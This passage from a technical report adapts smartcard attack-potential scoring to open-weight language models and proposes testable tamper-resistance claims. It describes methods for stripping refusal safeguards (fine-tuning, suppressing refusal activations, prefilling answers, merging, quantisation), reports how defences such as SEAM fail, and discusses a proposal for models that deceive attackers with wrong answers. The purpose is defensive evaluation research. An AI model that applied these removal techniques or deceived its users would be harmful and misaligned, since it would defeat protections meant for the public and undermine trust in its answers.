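Neither intuition nor a chance success is enough. Three months of failure would not justify the extra points either, because it gives no measurement from which to calculate a longer time. If the developer challenges a well-supported estimate, the laboratory must do tests beyond those already planned and inform the certification body.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer submits a bank card for evaluation at AVA_VAN.5. Each card has its own secret key. The evaluators find that they can recover the key by firing a laser at the chip during encryption and comparing the faulty results with correct ones. They use no open samples. They score the attack as follows:

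| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a month: 3 | under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | restricted: 2 | public: 0 |
| Access to samples | under 30: 1 | under 30: 2 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | not required: 0 | not applicable |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** |

The first attacker needs a document that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, while the second can do without it because the script includes the relevant details. Both need an expert and a laser workstation and can expect to destroy some chips.

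The total is 28, in the Moderate band, so the card resists attackers with Moderate attack potential, but an attacker with High potential could break it. AVA_VAN.5 requires 31 points on every attack path, so the card fails even if every other attack the laboratory tried would score 40. It could still pass AVA_VAN.4, which requires resistance only to Moderate attackers. The evaluators would then report the laser attack as a residual vulnerability under the Common Criteria (2022) methodology.

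The developer might argue that repeating the attack would take more than a week. That would raise the score for exploitation time from 4 to 6 and the total to 30, which still fails. If the developer could also show that finding the attack takes more than a month, the score for identification time would rise from 3 to 5 and the total to 32, and the unchanged card would pass.

If the cards were instead designed to share one master key and the attack revealed it, exploitation would add no points. The total would fall from 28 to 14, which is too low for any rating.

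The total also doesn't show how the effort is divided between identification and exploitation. One attack might take a team of experts more than a month to develop, with critical design information, a bespoke machine and fewer than ten samples. If a proficient attacker could then repeat it in less than an hour with standard equipment, it would score 23 for identification and 4 for exploitation. Another attack might need a proficient attacker, specialised equipment, 10 to 29 samples and more than a month, both the first time and every time after that. It would score 11 for identification and 16 for exploitation. Both total 27, but a bank should worry much more about the first, because once a script is available criminals could use it on thousands of cards.

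### An agreed ordering, not a measured cost

The scale ranks attacks by difficulty, but its points do not convert into euros or hours. Experts in the field have agreed that an attack with 31 points should count as harder than one with 20. A score of 28 does not mean that an attack costs twice as much as one that scores 14. In the identification phase, for example, taking more than a month instead of slightly less adds two points. Replacing a specialised machine with a bespoke one also adds two points, although it could cost several hundred thousand euros more.

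The points originated with the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes it as industry-led and says it includes certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users. Its members can use many past evaluations and a shared list of attacks, so their judgements are probably better than an individual's. But developers have a commercial interest in how the group rates attacks, and certification bodies need the results to be consistent as well as realistic.

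Each score is a matter of judgement too. The laboratory must justify its choices, and the developer can challenge them. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. It can also be unclear which factor to score. When an attack needs complex software that nobody sells, evaluators can count it as bespoke equipment or count the time and expertise needed to write it. ENISA also says that an attack with bespoke equipment should be rated at least Moderate, so the experts' expectations about the result partly determine the score.

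The certification body can also decide that a type of attack is "mature", a term from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). Developing the technique then earns no points for time or expertise. If the laser attack in the example were declared mature, its total could fall by up to eight points, from 28 to 20, which is only Basic. The drop would probably be smaller, because someone would still have to adapt the technique to this card.

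Research on cars shows how much such judgements can matter. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined the example points table in ISO/SAE 21434, a security standard for road vehicles. The table does not score identification and exploitation separately. They rated four hardware attacks on unprotected components, varying whether the attacker was the first to carry out the attack or followed a published procedure, and whether the attacker was an owner with unlimited access to the car or a stranger with little time. The rating changed for three of the four attacks. An attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a software check received every possible rating, from very low feasibility to high, for the same component.

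Scoring identification and exploitation separately should reduce this problem, because evaluators no longer have to choose whether to score the first attacker's effort or a follower's. They still have to judge how much of the attack is already public. Breier and Hou also cite car industry researchers who found that attack-potential ratings were inconsistent and often did not reflect reality. That criticism concerns the automotive version. Smartcard evaluators have more shared experience and closer supervision, but they rely on the same kind of estimate.

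Evaluators' experience is also mostly with smartcards, which by Slegers' count accounted for 92 percent of the AVA_VAN.5 certificates issued in the five years before 2017. O'Donoghue, who chairs the attack experts' group at GlobalPlatform, writes that evaluators now apply the method outside its intended uses, because there are few accepted alternatives. Counting samples makes sense if an attack destroys chips, for example, but has little relevance to a remote attack on software.

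O'Donoghue also says that the method does not really consider attacks with several parts. He describes an attack on the secure area of a phone's processor that combined four vulnerabilities. Each alone would earn only 6 to 8 points for identification, but successful attacks of this kind are rare because most vulnerabilities turn out not to be exploitable. Under ENISA's rules, expertise and equipment normally count once for the whole path, at the highest level needed. Combining four discoveries therefore adds points mainly for elapsed time, and going from under a week to over a month adds only three points in the identification phase.

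## What happens when the smartcard score is applied to model weights

ENISA's smartcard table is easy to fill in for an attack on an open-weight model, but even the hardest attack on the released files scores too low to reach the Moderate band. The scores below were calculated for this report using the unaltered table, and no laboratory or certification body has endorsed them.

### An easy attack and the hardest possible one

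The easy attack removes a chat model's refusal safeguard with a published method. The attacker is proficient enough to follow the method and finishes within a day on one graphics card (GPU). ENISA counts even a high-end GPU as standard equipment.

For the hardest attack, experts from several fields work for more than four months, using several kinds of machine that cost over €200,000 each. They need nothing from the developer except the released files, so the factors for secret information, samples and open samples are all 0.

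| Factor | Easy attack | Hardest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a day: 1 | over four months: 6 |
| Expertise | proficient: 2 | multiple expert: 7 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Access to samples | under 10: 0 | under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | standard: 1 | multiple bespoke: 7 |
| Open samples | not required: 0 | not required: 0 |
| **Identification** | **4** | **20** |
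| Exploitation | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| **Total** | **4 to 6** | **20 to 22** |

Exploitation adds almost nothing to either score. ENISA gives no exploitation points when the first attacker has extracted a master key that works on every card. A tampered model has the same effect, since the next person only needs a copy of it. An evaluator might add 2 points for the computer that runs the copy.

The easy attack scores far below the 16 points at which Basic begins. If nobody shared the tampered model and every user had to repeat the removal, exploitation would add 7 points, but the total of 11 would still be too low for a rating. Removal can be even easier. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reports that an automated tool can do it in as little as a few minutes, with hardly any input from the user. Time and expertise would then score 0, and identification would score 1.

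The hardest attack scores 20, at the top of the Basic range, or 22 with the extra points for a computer, which puts it in the Enhanced-Basic range. AVA_VAN.5 requires a score of at least 31. A bank card that can be broken by a 28-point laser attack fails that evaluation, yet no open-weight model could score even 28 if the attacker needs only the released files.

Even a score of 20 is generous, because ENISA reserves "multiple bespoke" for attacks that need different types of bespoke equipment at different steps, and tampering with a model mostly needs one type, GPUs. A team of machine learning experts and virologists who worked for over four months with specialised equipment would score 6 + 7 + 3 = 16, the lowest score in the Basic range.

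### Arguments for a higher score

A developer could object that a total of 20 is too low, because ENISA wants any attack with bespoke equipment to rate at least Moderate. This conflict is less likely with smartcards, because an expert who needs a bespoke machine in both phases scores 20 points for expertise and equipment before any time is counted. An evaluator could resolve the conflict by raising the model to Moderate or by deciding that the equipment is not bespoke. The lower equipment classification seems more realistic. A server full of data-centre GPUs can cost more than €200,000, but anyone can rent one by the hour, and ENISA lets evaluators reconsider equipment that attackers can rent.

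Secret information could add points too. Suppose an attack worked only with details of the training process that a small group of staff held. The knowledge factor would add 6 points, or 9 if only a few individuals had the information, and the hardest attack would score 26 or 29, both of which are Moderate. But fine-tuning and activation editing need only the weights. Since a product fails on its weakest attack path, a secret doesn't improve the result if an easier attack works without it.

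The "not practical" rating is a bigger loophole because it makes the whole attack path High. An attack that takes a year can still lead to harm, because nobody replaces the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the model that wrote them is out of date. But a developer might argue that such an attack is not practical because better models will have replaced this one by then. ENISA accepts similar reasoning for cards because issuers normally replace them every few years. If a scale for models kept this rating at all, it should depend on how long the harm lasts rather than how long the model stays popular.

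### One tampered copy serves everyone

The exploitation phase can add as many as 35 points to a card's score but at most 2 to a model's, which is the main reason the totals are so low. The table correctly reflects how easily people can copy a tampered model.

Other schemes have tried to account for attacks that spread as software, including GlobalPlatform's scheme for the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a phone's processor. *Certification of the Trusted Execution Environment* (Lavatelli and Sibert, 2013) describes its threat model, in which one attacker finds a vulnerability and distributes malicious software that others run. Exploitation still scores at least 4 points, and 9 in a harder example, presumably because the software has to reach each phone. Someone using a tampered model does not need to break into a victim's device.

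The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, adapted the scale further. Its *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) adds a factor called replicability, worth up to 6 points if an attack works on very few copies of a program. Developers can earn these points by tying the software and its secrets to one device. An open-weight model would earn none, because everybody gets the same file. Under FIDO's table, the easy attack would score 3 and the hardest 14. FIDO's Basic band begins at 12, but a product needs 26 points for the L1+ certificate.

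The supply of tampered models is already large. In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's November 2026 article in the publication Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories of modified models and tested 20 representative models, which complied with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified models did. These counts don't show how many of the models are dangerous, because uploaders choose their own tags and a small model without safeguards may not be able to do much harm.

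Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, puts the number of downloads in the millions. That count can include researchers and repeat downloads, and Orr co-founded Alice, an AI safety company with an interest in the problem looking serious. But there is some evidence of criminal use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research in which cybercriminals increasingly used uncensored models to run malicious services. Customers of these services do not need to download a model.

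Redesigning the scale cannot restore the missing exploitation points. A scale for models could instead score only the first removal of a model's safeguards, using its own rating bands, with a separate entry for whether a tampered copy is already public. A developer could then report that the first removal was difficult and that it has already happened.

### Free copies and parallel attempts

Anyone can copy a model's weights perfectly at almost no cost, so the factor for access to samples is always 0. The FIDO Alliance also considers the number of samples irrelevant for software. It instead scores how hard it is to get access to working copies without the owner noticing, but an open-weight model would also score 0 on that.

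Free access also makes it harder for evaluators to keep up with attackers. Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that laboratories struggle to compete with the outside world when attackers can freely obtain and study a product. (The CEM is the general Common Criteria evaluation method.) This argument applies to popular open-weight models, which are among the easiest products to obtain and study.

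Elapsed time is a poor measure of effort because attackers can work on many copies at once. Suppose an attacker needs 100 training runs of 20 hours each to find a configuration that works. On one ordinary computer, the search takes almost three months and scores 5 points for time and 1 for equipment. On 100 rented computers, it takes less than a day and scores 1 for time, and 3 for equipment if the evaluator treats them like the hundreds of linked PCs that ENISA lists as specialised. The total score falls from 6 to 4, although the amount of computing is the same.

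An attacker can also work on smartcards in parallel, but needs more chips and more lasers. For models, total computation would be a better measure than time and equipment because it does not depend on how many machines share the work.

### Self-destructing models

Some cryptographic modules erase their keys when someone opens them, and researchers have tried to give models a comparable response to tampering. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) introduced the idea and a training method that makes a model harder to adapt for a harmful task. Its test case was fine-tuning a model to extract demographic information about people.

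Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, went further with a method called SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the whole model. It works on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the model's error on some data, and fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. Write g_a for the gradient on harmful examples and g_b for the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM trains the model to make this quantity as low as possible:

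(g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1, and a training step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. SEAM also trains the model to do badly on harmful examples from the start, so an attacker needs more steps, each of which does more damage.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on a Llama 2 model. Before any attack, the defended model averaged 50.8 percent on four general tests, compared with 51.6 percent for the undefended model. When they fine-tuned the defended model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, its average fell below 30 percent at the most aggressive setting, close to guessing on some of the tests. They also found the collapsed model extremely hard to restore.

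But an attacker does not need to restore it. They can start again from the original file, having lost only 250 steps of computation and learned that the attempt was too aggressive.

SEAM could still be useful if every attack either failed to make the model harmful or destroyed the model. Wang and colleagues report this result for a range of attacks, including some adapted to their defence. They did not test very large models, and they leave to future research other attacks designed to make a model harmful while preserving its abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested SEAM and TAR and found both susceptible.

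*Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes "defensive deception" as a response to attacks that remove a model's safeguards. The tampered model would give convincing but wrong answers, so the attacker might not realise that the attack had failed and so might never try again. In principle, this addresses the problem of restarting better than collapse does. Deception would probably work better against a novice asking about biology than against a programmer, who can run the model's code and see whether it works.

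A scale for models could credit a self-destructing model for the extra attempts an attacker needs by counting failed runs toward the total effort of the attack. It should not treat self-destruction as equivalent to erasing a key.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Card issuers can limit the damage after an attack by deactivating cards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot deactivate copies that people have already downloaded. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that developers also cannot watch for misuse, since people run the models on their own computers. It mentions someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building.

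Hosting sites can remove tampered copies, but only from their own servers. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a tampered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose uploader had marketed it for cyberattacks. Another tampered version from the same uploader was still available in November, as were other models that their makers advertised for hacking.

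A smartcard's score falls as attack techniques improve, and its manufacturer can respond with a better card. But a released model has to withstand every later attack with the safeguard it had on the day of release. Changing how points are assigned would not solve this. A grading scheme can at most date each grade and let it expire, while copies of the model remain in use.

### Harm comes in degrees

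An attacker either gets a smartcard's key or doesn't, and evaluators can estimate the work needed to complete a partial key. No similar estimate exists for a model that gives half-useful answers after tampering. More tampering might improve the answers or ruin the model.

Models also differ in how harmful they are before an attack. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2 percent of unsafe requests. An attack that raised this to 40 percent would be a success by some standards and a failure by others.

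SEAM shows how much the result depends on the definition of a compromised model. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 percent while its average on the general tests stays above 30 percent. They report that none of the attacks in their main comparison achieved this against SEAM. In another experiment, they trained the defence on some categories of harm and attacked the model with others. After the mildest of these attacks, the model scored 11.7 percent for harmfulness and 49.7 percent on the general tests, while the undefended model scored 27.1 percent for harmfulness. SEAM had cut the harmfulness score by more than half but still failed the paper's own criterion, which it would have passed if the harmfulness threshold had been 15 percent.

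This problem is easier to fix than the others. A scheme can set a harm threshold and a utility floor before testing begins, and evaluators can score the easiest attack that meets both. They could also use several harm thresholds. An attacker might need a day to make a model mildly harmful and three months to make it severely harmful, and a reader would learn more from both figures than from either alone.

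### The missing factor for harmful data

The smartcard table has no category for harmful training data, and its knowledge factor covers only information about the product itself. An evaluator could count the work of creating the data under time and expertise, but data that the attacker buys or downloads might score no points. Data from the $200,000 biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues drew on could therefore score 0, while a machine that cost slightly more than €200,000 would score 5 points in the identification phase.

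Leaving out a data factor hardly matters for refusal safeguards, because an attacker needs so little data to overcome them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that overcame the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's service on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. For ignorance safeguards, data may take more of an attacker's resources than anything else. A table without a data factor would therefore underrate these safeguards, which have so far resisted fine-tuning best.

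The factor would be easy to add, with levels running from public data to data that only specialists with laboratory experience can produce. If the top level earned 7 points, the same as for multiple experts, the hardest attack's score would rise from 20 to 27 and the model would be rated Moderate. But that rating would not mean the same as it does for a smartcard, because the bands are based on long experience with smartcards. A new factor needs new bands, and nobody has enough experience of attacking models to set them with confidence.

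Harmful data can also be reused to train any model, whereas a script for a laser attack applies to only one type of card. Once someone publishes a dataset about dangerous viruses, every model with an ignorance safeguard on that subject loses its points for data at the same time.

### Unprotected alternatives

ENISA reduces the points for an open sample if attackers can buy a sibling product, a similar card with fewer protections. Attackers can use a sibling card only for practice, because it does not contain the target's keys. The principle has to go further for models, because people who want harmful help rarely need it from one particular model. A similar model without the safeguard may give them everything they want.

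The closest sibling is often the developer's own base model, which was trained on large amounts of text but not trained to refuse. Suppose it takes four months to remove the safeguard from a chat model, but one day to turn the base model into an equally capable assistant that never refuses. The safeguard then delays an attacker by only one day. Similarly, a developer who filters dangerous biology out of one model and releases an unfiltered version for comparison gives attackers a way around the filter.

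An evaluator should test the base model rather than assume it is easier to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues found signs that base models and their fully trained versions differ in tamper resistance, but in opposite directions for the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

Rival developers' models set the same kind of limit. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could develop working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. A criminal who can download a tampered GLM-5.3 has little reason to spend months tampering with a better-protected model that is no better at hacking.

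An attacker therefore needs only as much effort as the easiest route takes, whether that is removing the safeguard, adapting an unprotected model, or finding a model that somebody else has already tampered with. The safeguard affects only the first of these, so a claim about how hard it is to remove can be true but nearly worthless if another route is easy.

The limit also depends on the type of harm. A safeguard against biological misuse could be very useful on a model that contains more virology knowledge than any unprotected rival, even if the same model's safeguard against hacking is pointless. The limit can also change overnight when another company releases a model, so the alternatives don't belong in the score. An evaluator could list them next to the score, with a date and a separate entry for each type of harm.

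### Whether delay and deterrence still help

A developer can accept all of this and reply that somebody has to remove the safeguard first. If that takes four months and a lot of money, the safeguard has at least delayed misuse by four months, and perhaps nobody will bother. Stokel-Walker similarly argues that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this falls short of making stripped models available to everyone.

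Ordinary models can lose their refusals within a month of release. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and that a start-up launched a commercial version without its refusals on the last day of that month. This shows how quickly people act when refusals are easy to remove. It is weak evidence about a safeguard that takes months of expert work to remove, because a start-up facing one might choose an easier model instead.

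Deterrence is harder to achieve than it sounds because it has to work on everyone. Suppose n people would like to publish a tampered copy and each has an independent probability p of doing so. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5,000 such people each have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a tampered copy, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99 percent. A better safeguard that halves each person's chance lowers that figure only to 92 percent, and one that makes success ten times less likely lowers it to 39 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest increase in difficulty does very little when many people are trying, while a very large one could matter.

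A high cost might also change what the first attacker does with the stripped model. People upload stripped models for free partly because stripping them costs so little. Someone who had spent €200,000 might prefer to sell access, and an investor quoted by 商傳媒 already fears a "grey market" for such models. Fewer people would probably pay for access than download a free copy, but this protection ends as soon as one buyer leaks the weights.

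Researchers could test the reply directly. They would measure the time from a model's release to the first public copy that exceeds a set harm threshold and keeps a set level of ability. They would compare this time for models with and without a tamper-resistant safeguard, matched for ability and popularity. If the times were the same, the safeguard had not delayed removal. The comparison would need regular updates, because AI agents may reduce the skill needed to remove safeguards.

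A proven delay is worth more against some harms than others. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a four-month delay may give companies enough time to find and fix many of those flaws first. The same delay would do much less against a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer, and the tampered copy will still be available afterwards.

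## How to write a graded claim that a test can refute

Before anyone can test a claim that a safeguard delays or deters attackers, the developer has to specify the model file, the outcome the safeguard should prevent, the attacks covered, the attacker's budget, the harm threshold, the utility floor, the evidence and an expiry date. If any of these is missing, the developer can use the gap to explain away a failed test.

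Writing a claim out in full can expose a weakness. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) examines TaylorMLP, a scheme that publishes a model's weights in an altered form to keep users from obtaining the originals. The paper formally defines what such a scheme should guarantee, then shows ways to recover the weights, so TaylorMLP does not meet its informal security claims.

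### What each field should contain

Developers often release several versions of a model, such as a base model, a chat model and a compressed copy that runs on a laptop. A test of one version is weak evidence about the others, so the claim has to identify the exact file. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, lets anyone check that they are attacking the right one. The claim also shouldn't carry over automatically to the next version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommends new tests whenever the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially.

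A claim needs to describe the protected outcome and name a test for it. Nobody can measure "no help with biological weapons" directly, so researchers use substitutes. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on knowledge related to biological threats, and found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options together. Attacks on the activations of their filtered models worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when answers were scored separately. The researchers suspect that the attacked models had become better at multiple-choice tests rather than at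 biology. A claim that doesn't specify the format could therefore be true or false depending on which version the tester picks.

The developer also has to list the attack classes that the claim covers and excludes. The exclusions matter because safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning can fail against attacks that involve no training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that harmful requests succeeded less than 10 percent of the time against models with such safeguards, but that two of these attacks raised the rate to between 16 and 97 percent. One suppresses the internal pattern that accompanies refusals, and the other writes the beginning of the model's answer for it. Casper and colleagues list other modifications that can weaken safeguards, including removing some of the weights, storing weights at lower precision and merging the model with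 another. They note that researchers have not yet tested these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

Attackers can also combine classes of attack. O'Brien and colleagues found that some of their models resisted fine-tuning and some resisted answering from a supplied passage, but none resisted the two attacks combined. Developers who claim resistance to two classes should therefore say whether the claim covers their combination.

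*Fool's Gold* proposes making tampered models give convincing but wrong answers, and it states the scope of its claim unusually clearly. The attacker has full access to the model and can ask the same question up to 64 times and combine the answers. The main claim excludes attackers who can get the correct hazardous details elsewhere. It also says only that the answers will be unreliable, not that none will be correct. An attacker with a perfect way of checking answers could still obtain a fully correct procedure for about 42 percent of the prompts given to one Qwen model. A reader told only that the model "deceives attackers" would probably expect a much lower figure.

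Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, so a developer has to choose its own harm threshold. For a knowledge test, it might choose the midpoint between the score expected from guessing and the score of the same model without its safeguard. If these are 25 and 55 percent, the threshold is 40 percent. This is easy to explain, but it has no particular connection to real danger. A threshold set for one test also can't be reused for another. When Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT, their main measure of harm, with three other harm tests on tampered models, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, so a tampered model could reach the threshold on one test but not on another.

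The utility floor keeps an attack that wrecks the model from counting as a success. Hossain and colleagues checked their floor, 90 percent of the released model's MMLU-Pro score, against tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10 percent, the score on each other test fell by at least that much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. One general test is therefore a reasonable substitute for several, though the floor for a claim about hacking should probably be based on a coding test.

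A model that was already poor before any attack can still meet a relative floor. Two defences in the same study, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from between 38 and 46 percent to between 7 and 9 percent before any attack. Keeping 90 percent of such a low score means little, so the claim should also give the released model's actual score. With the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used, measurement error could easily give a model whose true score is 45 percent a score of 41 or 49. A 10 percent loss from 45 is only 4.5 points, so a tampered model close to the floor needs a longer test.

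The evidence field should record who tested the claim, what access they had and how much they spent, including on failed attacks. The claim needs an expiry date because attacks get cheaper while the released weights stay the same.

### The claim as a formula

Write M for the released model and M_a for the same model after attack a. H measures harm and U measures general ability. A is the set of attacks covered, B is the budget, h is the harm threshold and δ is the share of general ability that an attack may destroy. The claim is then:

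No attack a in A with cost(a) ≤ B produces a model M_a with both H(M_a) ≥ h and U(M_a) ≥ (1 − δ) · U(M).

Suppose h is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the released model scores 44 percent for general ability, which puts the floor at 39.6 percent. An attack that produces a harm score of 0.55 and leaves general ability at 40 percent refutes the claim, even if a thousand other attacks have failed. An attack does not refute it if it reaches a harm score of 0.8 but cuts general ability to 20 percent, or if it leaves general ability at 43 percent but reaches a harm score of only 0.3.

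In this formula, a developer can make a claim stronger by covering more attacks, allowing a larger budget, lowering h or raising δ. Lowering h means that milder harm counts as a success for the attacker, and raising δ means that attacks that do more damage to the model also count. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the permitted loss from 10 to 20 percent, their attacks produced more harmful models, especially from two of the smaller Qwen3 models. Two developers who report the same budget may therefore be making quite different claims.

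An estimate of the resources an attack requires should include failed attempts. If a training run takes 5 GPU-hours and works one time in ten, an attacker should expect to use 50 GPU-hours, even if a tester was lucky enough to succeed on the first try. The estimate should also include the search for a method that works, unless that method is already public.

Suppose a tester uses 4,000 GPU-hours to find an attack that takes one hour to run. A claim with a budget of 100 GPU-hours still holds, because finding the attack took far more than that. But if the tester publishes the method, the next attacker needs only an hour, and the claim is no longer true. A claim should therefore give the date on which its compute figures were correct, and the developer should withdraw it when someone publishes an attack that fits within the budget.

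### The same attack in different units

The budget is the hardest field to write because each unit gives a different impression. O'Brien and colleagues' main fine-tuning attack on their filtered models can be measured in at least eight ways:

| Unit | Size of the attack | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser steps | up to 10,000 | how much text each step uses |
| Training tokens | 305 million | how much of the text is repeated |
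| Different documents | about 24,000, each used twice | how hard they were to obtain |
| Compute | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations | the search for good settings |
| GPU time | 34 GPU-hours | the speed of the GPU |
| Rental cost | about $140, assuming $4 per GPU-hour | data and labour |
| Share of original training | about 0.06 percent of the tokens | everything except the amount of text |
| Runs | 4 | how much each run differs from the others |

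(A token is a word or part of a word. The compute figure uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token.)

The 10,000-step attack was larger than any earlier attack that O'Brien and colleagues compared it with, but two rented GPUs could finish it in 17 hours for $140. That price assumes the attacker already has the documents, which the people who compiled them share with researchers who apply for access. A developer could honestly describe the same test as resistance to 10,000 steps, which sounds serious, or as resistance to a $140 attack, which sounds trivial.

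An attack that uses very little data can still require trying many training configurations. Hossain and colleagues brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a harm score of 0.93 with just 64 training examples, but they tried 30 configurations to get there. A claim measured only in examples would leave out those 30 runs and understate the attacker's effort.

Results in different units are also hard to compare. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several early demonstrations of safeguard removal. One team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, while another needed roughly 100 examples. A reader can't tell from these figures alone which attack was easier.

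Limits on working time and expertise cover things that the other units miss, but they are harder to verify. A team may not remember how long it spent on failed ideas, and "expert" can mean many things. These limits may also go out of date fastest. If an AI agent can search for an attack overnight, a task that once took a skilled engineer a week may need only ten minutes of human attention.

### Why the budget should be a list of limits

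Converting these quantities into points and adding them up, as smartcard evaluators do, hides who could carry out the attack. Suppose a scheme gave one point for every 100 GPU-hours and one for every day of a virologist's work. An attack that took 1,000 GPU-hours and no virologist would score 10, and so would one that took ten days of a virologist's work and no significant computing. A criminal with stolen cloud accounts could manage only the first, and a disgruntled scientist perhaps only the second. If GPU prices halved, only the first attack would become cheaper, but both would still score 10.

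A budget written as a list, or vector, sets a separate limit for each resource, for example 100 GPU-hours, public data and one week of work by one person. An attack is within budget only if it stays within every limit. If prices or tools change, readers can see which limit has become too easy to meet.

Claims with vector budgets can be hard to rank. If one claim allows more computing and another more data, neither is clearly stronger. A point total would rank them, but the ranking would depend on how somebody had chosen the points. A vector budget can also exclude an attack that most people would consider easier than many it includes. For example, an attack that takes eight days and almost no computing falls outside a budget of 100 GPU-hours and one week. Testers should publish near misses like this even though they don't refute the claim.

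Developers could also abuse a vector by setting one limit very low. A claim that a model withstands a million GPU-hours of training means very little if the attacker may use only five training examples. A common scale reduces this risk because it fixes all the limits for each grade in advance.

### Attacker tiers in AI security

Several frameworks already sort attackers on AI systems into tiers. The best known comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* concerns the theft of weights from developers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend the framework to the theft of research ideas and reprint its definitions of "operational capacity" (OC):

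| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited security expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | one, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100, from various professions | a year | up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion |

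The definitions also cover infrastructure and prior access to the organisation, and OC3 includes insiders with far less money than the table suggests. Each tier has a matching security level. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attackers, and so on up to SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations in OC5. RAND evidently had less confidence in claims about the highest level.

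These levels don't apply to published weights, which RAND excludes because securing particular copies no longer has any value. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) doesn't apply either, because it protects assets that AI companies hold. It requires networks with no outside connection, physical limits on how fast data can leave the most sensitive areas, and encryption devices validated to at least level 3 of FIPS 140-3. These requirements don't affect someone who has downloaded the weights. A developer who described an open-weight model as "SL3" would be applying a measure of how well a company guards secret weights to weights that are already public.

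RAND's way of describing attackers is still useful. Each tier has a short name, such as "amateur attempts", but the numbers take precedence over the name, so two readers with different ideas of an amateur can agree on what the tier includes. RAND admits that it has simplified several factors into one scale and that some attackers will fit no tier well. It also warns against relying on the full cost of developing an attack, because states reuse tools they already have and spend much less on each new operation. Attackers who have already collected harmful training data for another model can also spend less by reusing it.

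RAND's dollar amounts are less useful. An attacker who removes a refusal safeguard for under $200 spends less than a fifth of the lowest tier's budget. A scale for open weights needs finer divisions at the bottom than RAND's, because most current safeguards fail there.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. For AI chips with built-in controls, such as limits on how much computing a chip may do, he proposes three tiers of attacker: companies avoiding rules or fees, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. Against the first two, tampering only has to cost more than complying. Against states, it is enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. He considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one by one. Neither standard fits open weights well,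 because nobody inspects downloaded copies and an attacker has to alter a model only once.

Tse and colleagues are the only ones of these who describe attackers on open weights specifically:

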